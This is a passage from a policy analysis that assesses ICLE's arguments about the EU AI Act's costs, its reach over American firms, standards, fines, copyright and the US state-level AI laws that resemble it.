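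Companies may still have been preparing for the Act. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, writes that some firms appear to have slowed or paused launches "at least in part" because of it. But ICLE would have to separate the Act's effect from other causes of these delays before counting the lost revenue as a cost of the Act.

Barczentewicz was more cautious in his statement for ICLE (2024). He found it difficult to say whether the Act would have much effect overall, "positively or negatively", because so much depended on rules that did not exist yet. He was more confident that privacy and copyright law held European developers back, and he criticised the Act for not addressing those problems. The two documents can both be right, since a law can cost large companies money without much changing what they build. Still, the high-risk duties had not begun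 when ICLE wrote the filing, so ICLE had little new evidence for a firmer conclusion.

ICLE has good reason to distrust low official forecasts. Barczentewicz notes in Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025) that the Commission expected the Digital Markets Act to cost all the regulated platforms a total of about €10 million a year. CCIA's estimate for American companies is about a hundred times that. CCIA is those companies' trade association, but even if its estimate is greatly exaggerated, the official forecast would still be far too low.

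### The GDPR as a precedent

ICLE also cites research on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Giorgio Presidente and Carl Benedikt Frey found that the law cut affected firms' profits by 8.1% on average and their sales by 2.2%. ICLE concludes that compliance costs caused most of the harm, because profits fell more than sales.

That inference is weak. A firm with sales of 100, variable costs of 40 and fixed costs of 50 makes a profit of 10. If its sales fall by 2.2%, its profit falls by 13%, to about 8.7, even with no compliance costs. The comparison between firms of different sizes is better evidence. Small information-technology firms lost 12.1% of their profits and large ones lost 4.6%, as ICLE's account of fixed costs would predict.

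Two other studies cited in the filing measured how firms responded to the GDPR. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud-computing provider and found that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%. European firms then stored 26% less data and processed 15% less. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store to leave and halved the number of new apps entering it.

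These percentages cannot be used to forecast the AI Act's effects. The GDPR applies to almost any business that holds personal data, including the maker of a simple game with user accounts. Most such apps would have no high-risk duties under the AI Act, even if they used AI. The GDPR also directly affects how much data firms store by limiting what they may collect and keep, while Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems. The difference between large and small firms is more likely to appear under the AI Act too, because it comes from the cost of compliance rather than anything specific to privacy.

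### Uncertainty and investment

ICLE's other mechanism works through investors. The earlier discussion of option value was about governments that wait before regulating, but firms can also gain by waiting. Suppose a product costs €10 million to develop and will bring in €15 million if regulators treat it as low-risk, but only €7 million if they treat it as high-risk. Each outcome is equally likely. Investing now has an expected profit of

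0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 7 − 10 = €1 million.

A firm that waits a year for the decision invests only in the good case. Its expected profit is 0.5 × (15 − 10) = €2.5 million, or about €2.3 million after discounting at 10%. The firm therefore waits, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

Meyers, a researcher at CERRE who thinks the Act can work if regulators apply it proportionately, shares this concern. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, so a firm might design a product for the low-risk tier and then face new duties that make it commercially unviable. He wants the authorities to use that power cautiously. Having fewer laws can also leave firms uncertain. ICLE complains that the EU left liability for AI harms unresolved when it withdrew a planned directive, and Meyers thinks the directive could have made responsibilities clearer.

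Late guidance has had a similar effect. In a 2025 document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission admitted that missing standards and other delays risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" and slowing innovation. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance supports the Act's goals but makes the same complaint on behalf of small firms in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. The Digital Omnibus has since given firms more time.

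There is little evidence that investors have pulled back. Nearly three quarters of the roughly 15 venture capital funds in Liebl and Klein's survey expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive, and the funds considered high-risk start-ups less attractive. Yet 40% of the funds said they still needed to learn about the risk categories. A few years later, the appliedAI Institute examined actual funding and found no difference between high-risk start-ups and others. It warns that this finding is only descriptive and that investors may react more strongly once the duties apply.

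### Europe's position in AI

Critics often point to how few large models come from Europe. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, published in September 2025, counts 40 from American companies in the previous year, 15 from China and three from the EU, and argues that the Act will widen the gap. That month, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for suspending the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

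The EU already trailed the United States in AI start-up investment before the Act. In 2021, the year the Commission proposed it, EU start-ups received 6% of worldwide investment in AI start-ups and American ones received 53%, according to OECD figures in Liebl and Klein's report. Meyers, citing Anu Bradford, writes that other factors seem to matter much more than regulation in explaining Europe's weak growth. The Act could still make it harder for Europe to catch up.

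Silicon Continent also describes an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each child. He would not enter Europe because he believed his product would soon be illegal there. But the Act allows software that evaluates learning, subject to the conditions for high-risk systems, and bans only the reading of pupils' emotions. Europe still lost a product because of his mistake, so the law's complexity can deter firms more than its duties alone would.

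Industry surveys report larger effects. According to The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, 60% of small technology firms in the EU and UK had faced delays accessing the most advanced models, and 58% of developers reported launch delays due to regulation. The App Association puts the average loss at €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm. But the survey combines the EU with the UK, which the AI Act does not govern, and covers digital regulation in general, so it cannot show how much of the loss the Act caused.

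ICLE overlooks that the Act's common rules could benefit firms by lowering barriers between member states. Its chapter on the GDPR quotes Draghi, who cites an IMF estimate that these barriers act like a 110% tariff on services. If ten countries each had an AI law that cost €60,000 to obey, a firm selling in all ten would pay €600,000. A single EU law that cost €300,000 would halve that, but a firm selling in only one country would pay €300,000 instead of €60,000.

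The saving depends on authorities in 27 countries interpreting the law the same way. Meyers warns that they may not, because national regulators interpreted the GDPR differently and governments are giving responsibility for the AI Act to different kinds of agency.

Companies have mixed views of European AI regulation. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Companies welcomed EU-wide rules in place of national ones, and some participants saw compliance as a competitive advantage. But participants also described sceptical investors, longer development times, a disproportionate burden on small firms, and firms that avoided high-risk products altogether. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the study shows which effects firms report but not how common they are.

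A survey by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of European respondents thought regulation helped their organisations innovate with data and achieve business results. But the respondents work in AI governance, and regulation creates demand for their jobs.

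## Effects on American companies and American law

The AI Act binds American firms that do business in Europe, and American legislators may copy it. In its 2025 trade filing, ICLE complains that the Act reaches too far into American business, but it also says that other governments are declining to follow the EU's example.

### Systems whose output is used in Europe

The Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) extends it to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is "used in the Union". ICLE gives the example of a financial firm that runs its own model in New York and sends a risk assessment to a European client. The Act applies because the client uses the assessment in Europe. ICLE says the same of a Chicago consultancy that uses AI to advise a European company on strategy.

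The Act places little burden on a firm within its scope unless it attaches duties to what the firm does. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The high-risk duties will apply to the New York model from December 2027 if it scores Europeans who apply for loans, but not if it estimates the chance that a company defaults on its bonds. Strategy advice is not on the list, although a consultancy that built its own text generator might have to mark the text as synthetic.

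ICLE adds that American exports of information and communications services to the EU have exceeded $220 billion in recent years and the Act covers significant portions of them. It does not estimate how much of this trade involves high-risk AI, though that share largely determines the cost.

According to the Act's preamble, Article 2(1)(c) is meant to prevent evasion. Without it, a bank in Frankfurt could avoid the high-risk duties by sending its loan applications to New York for scoring. ICLE wants to limit the provision to systems "specifically targeted at the EU market", which could let the bank avoid those duties by using a model built to score American borrowers.

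ICLE's objection is stronger when a firm cannot control what its customers do with the output. Article 2(1)(c) does not require the firm to know that someone will use the output in Europe, but Recital 22, in the preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" there. As Kaminski and Selbst explain, EU courts interpret a law's articles in light of the purposes stated in its recitals. A court might therefore excuse a firm whose American client forwarded a report to Paris without telling the firm. Adding "intended" to the article itself would remove the doubt and still cover the case of the Frankfurt bank.

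### Votes on standards and fines on worldwide turnover

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies that operate under EU law, run the joint committee that is writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. According to ICLE, Europe's national standards bodies nominate the experts and hold the votes, while American firms and standards organisations may only observe or comment. American representatives can vote in the international bodies ISO and IEC. ICLE fears that a European standard could raise American developers' costs without mentioning nationality, by prescribing data structures or test methods that European developers already use and American ones do not.

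ICLE gives no example of an AI standard that does this. Large American companies also have more influence than the voting rules alone give them, because their European subsidiaries can take part through national bodies. A small firm with no European office cannot take part this way. It can still ignore the standards and prove compliance another way, but this is likely to cost more.

ICLE also invokes the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, under which conformity assessments must not be stricter than necessary. This argument is weak for most stand-alone systems because their providers carry out the assessments themselves. In addition, the agreement covers only goods, and it is unsettled whether software sold on its own counts as a good.

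ICLE objects that because the ceiling on fines depends on worldwide turnover, large American firms face "far larger absolute penalties than EU firms of comparable size" that operate mainly in Europe. This is true only if size means European sales. Suppose two firms each have a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and break a high-risk duty. The maximum fine for each is 3%, or €300 million. That is 3% of European revenue for a firm that makes all its sales in the EU, but 30% for one that makes only €1 billion of its sales there, or three years of its European profit at a 10% margin.

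The rule therefore weighs more heavily on global firms, and a cautious one might leave Europe because of it. But a German multinational with the same sales faces the same ceiling. A ceiling based on European sales would also deter less, since a global company could pay the fine out of profits made elsewhere. The €300 million figure is a maximum, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was when setting a fine.

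### Copyright and training done abroad

Recital 106 says the Article 53 duty to have a copyright policy applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

Copyright is normally territorial, so the law of the place where someone makes a copy decides whether the copy is legal. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) asks whether a provider may release a model in the EU if it trained the model lawfully in a country with different rules. He wrote the paper for a Brussels think tank with funding from Meta and Google, which both have an interest in the answer.

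Suppose an American developer copies a German publisher's books in Virginia, although the publisher has opted out, and an American court rules that this is fair use. The developer can argue that it has complied with EU copyright law because that law does not govern copying in Virginia. On this reading, Recital 106 adds a duty that Article 53 does not contain, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override the articles. The Commission can answer that Article 53 sets a condition for selling in Europe and does not make the copying in Virginia illegal. Quintais likewise distinguishes the Act, a public law that imposes duties on providers, from copyright, which private owners enforce themselves. The publisher might therefore have no copyright claim over the copies in Virginia, but the Commission could still fine the developer for an inadequate copyright policy.

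The preamble softens the rule because it does not require the AI Office to check training data work by work. Even so, training one model for Europe and another for everyone else is expensive. If Recital 106 prevails, many developers will probably follow European opt-outs worldwide or keep some models out of Europe.

### Whether American legislators copy the Act

What Anu Bradford calls the Brussels Effect can occur when firms apply EU rules everywhere or when other governments adopt similar laws. ICLE says the effect is "failing" for AI because the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the United States have chosen more flexible approaches. This claim is consistent with its complaint about Article 2(1)(c), since the Act can bind a New York firm whether or not any other government copies it. ICLE argues that the two problems compound each other because a global firm must obey the European law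 and several different ones elsewhere. But its evidence covers only governments, and it leaves out South Korea, which passed a law in 2024 with extra duties for "high-impact" AI.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the closest American counterpart to the EU AI Act. It regulated "high-risk" systems, divided duties between developers and deployers, and covered decisions about jobs, education and credit, which Annex III of the EU Act also lists. The governor signed it two months after the European Parliament approved the EU Act. The timing and vocabulary suggest European influence, though Colorado's law was narrower. It focused on algorithmic discrimination and required no conformity assessment before sale.

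Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case against the state, and a court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the high-risk framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). From January 2027, firms must meet transparency and documentation requirements when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers.

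Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its AI Act among the signs of concern that led Colorado to reconsider. That agreement came too late to have prompted the committee whose report shaped the new law, but the European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. Colorado's new law refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of artificial intelligence, which partly meets Stout's objection that "AI" is too broad a category.

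California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are more like the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. This similarity does not show that either state copied the EU, because developers had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023. SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations also matches one in an October 2023 US executive order, issued before EU negotiators agreed on their own figure. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the EU ties them to turnover.

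ICLE's claim therefore holds up well for the high-risk tier, since Colorado repealed the most similar American law before it took effect. It holds up less well for general-purpose models, since the EU and two large American states now impose similar requirements, even if they developed them separately.

### The case against a patchwork

Stout opposes separate AI laws in each American state. ICLE's *Kristian Stout Quoted in Reason on State-Level AI Regulation* reproduces his argument that a patchwork of state laws "threatens to impose substantial costs" without achieving the consumer protection that states want. He, Fruits and Sperry develop the argument in ICLE's filing to the White House. They write that a company selling hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California has to follow three sets of definitions, audits and disclosures.

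They also argue that one state can set the rule for all. California requires providers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and developers cannot realistically train a different model for each state. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to strike down state laws on such grounds. In a 2023 case about California's pork rules, it reasoned that producers could choose whether to sell there. Fruits and colleagues reply that the developer of an open model cannot make that choice, because anyone can take the model into any state.

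They want Congress to override state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. Their template is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

This proposal would solve little of the problem in their own example. New York City's law requires bias audits of hiring tools, and California's rules make employers responsible for discriminatory results. Both deal mainly with how employers use the software, so they might well remain in force. According to ICLE's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined concern uses and are unlikely to be overridden. ICLE offers this as reassurance that states would keep most of their powers, but it also means most of the patchwork would remain.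 SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most likely to be overridden because they regulate model developers directly.

ICLE's positions on European and American regulation are in some tension. The AI Act gives Europe a single set of rules, as Fruits and colleagues want for America. They would combine national uniformity with strategic forbearance, so their objection to the Act has to rest on what its rules require.

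Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt also failed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the White House threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with restrictive rules, and that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened.

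### ICLE's remedies and the official response

ICLE asks American negotiators to seek three changes besides a narrower Article 2(1)(c). It wants the EU to accept conformity assessments made under American standards, particularly the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also wants the EU to give Americans votes in the European standards committees and to replace rules such as Article 10 with performance standards, which specify results and let firms choose how to achieve them.

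Article 39 of the Act already lets American organisations assess AI systems if the EU and the United States sign an agreement, but they would have to test against European requirements. ICLE is asking for more than Article 39 allows, and NIST's framework is a poor substitute for the European requirements because it is voluntary guidance with no pass mark.

The case for performance standards is stronger. A regulator could cap the difference in a hiring tool's error rates between men and women and leave the choice of training data to the developer. It would still need rules for the test data, since a test on unrepresentative applicants would prove little. Article 10 requires providers to look for harmful biases and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them, so ICLE also overstates the requirement when it describes the goal as eliminating bias completely.

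ICLE rejects retaliatory tariffs because they would raise prices for American consumers and harm American firms. It prefers negotiation through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, but that forum had ended in failure by June 2026, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

The consumer group Public Citizen disputes that the Act is a trade barrier. In its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, filed in October 2025, the group asks the US Trade Representative to leave the Act off the annual list of foreign barriers. It wants the list limited to measures such as tariffs, quotas and import licences, excluding public-interest laws that treat domestic and foreign firms alike. It argues that governments have a right to regulate what companies sell in their markets, and that calling such laws barriers helps companies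 oppose similar American ones.

This is a good answer to the complaint about fines, and the Act's duties apply to France's Mistral as they do to OpenAI. It does not fully answer the complaint about standards, because a rule can apply equally to every firm and still favour those whose countries helped write it.

The Trade Representative agreed with ICLE. Its report of 31 March 2026 lists the AI Act as a trade barrier, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), an article by Public Citizen's trade director. The 2025 report also listed the Act, so the listing did not originate with ICLE's filing.

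American pressure has since focused on other European laws. ITIF describes talks about the Digital Markets Act, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reports that members of Congress asked in July for a trade investigation into that law and the Digital Services Act. In November the Trade Representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, the kind of measure ICLE had advised against. But Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the justification is manufacturing practices, not the AI Act.
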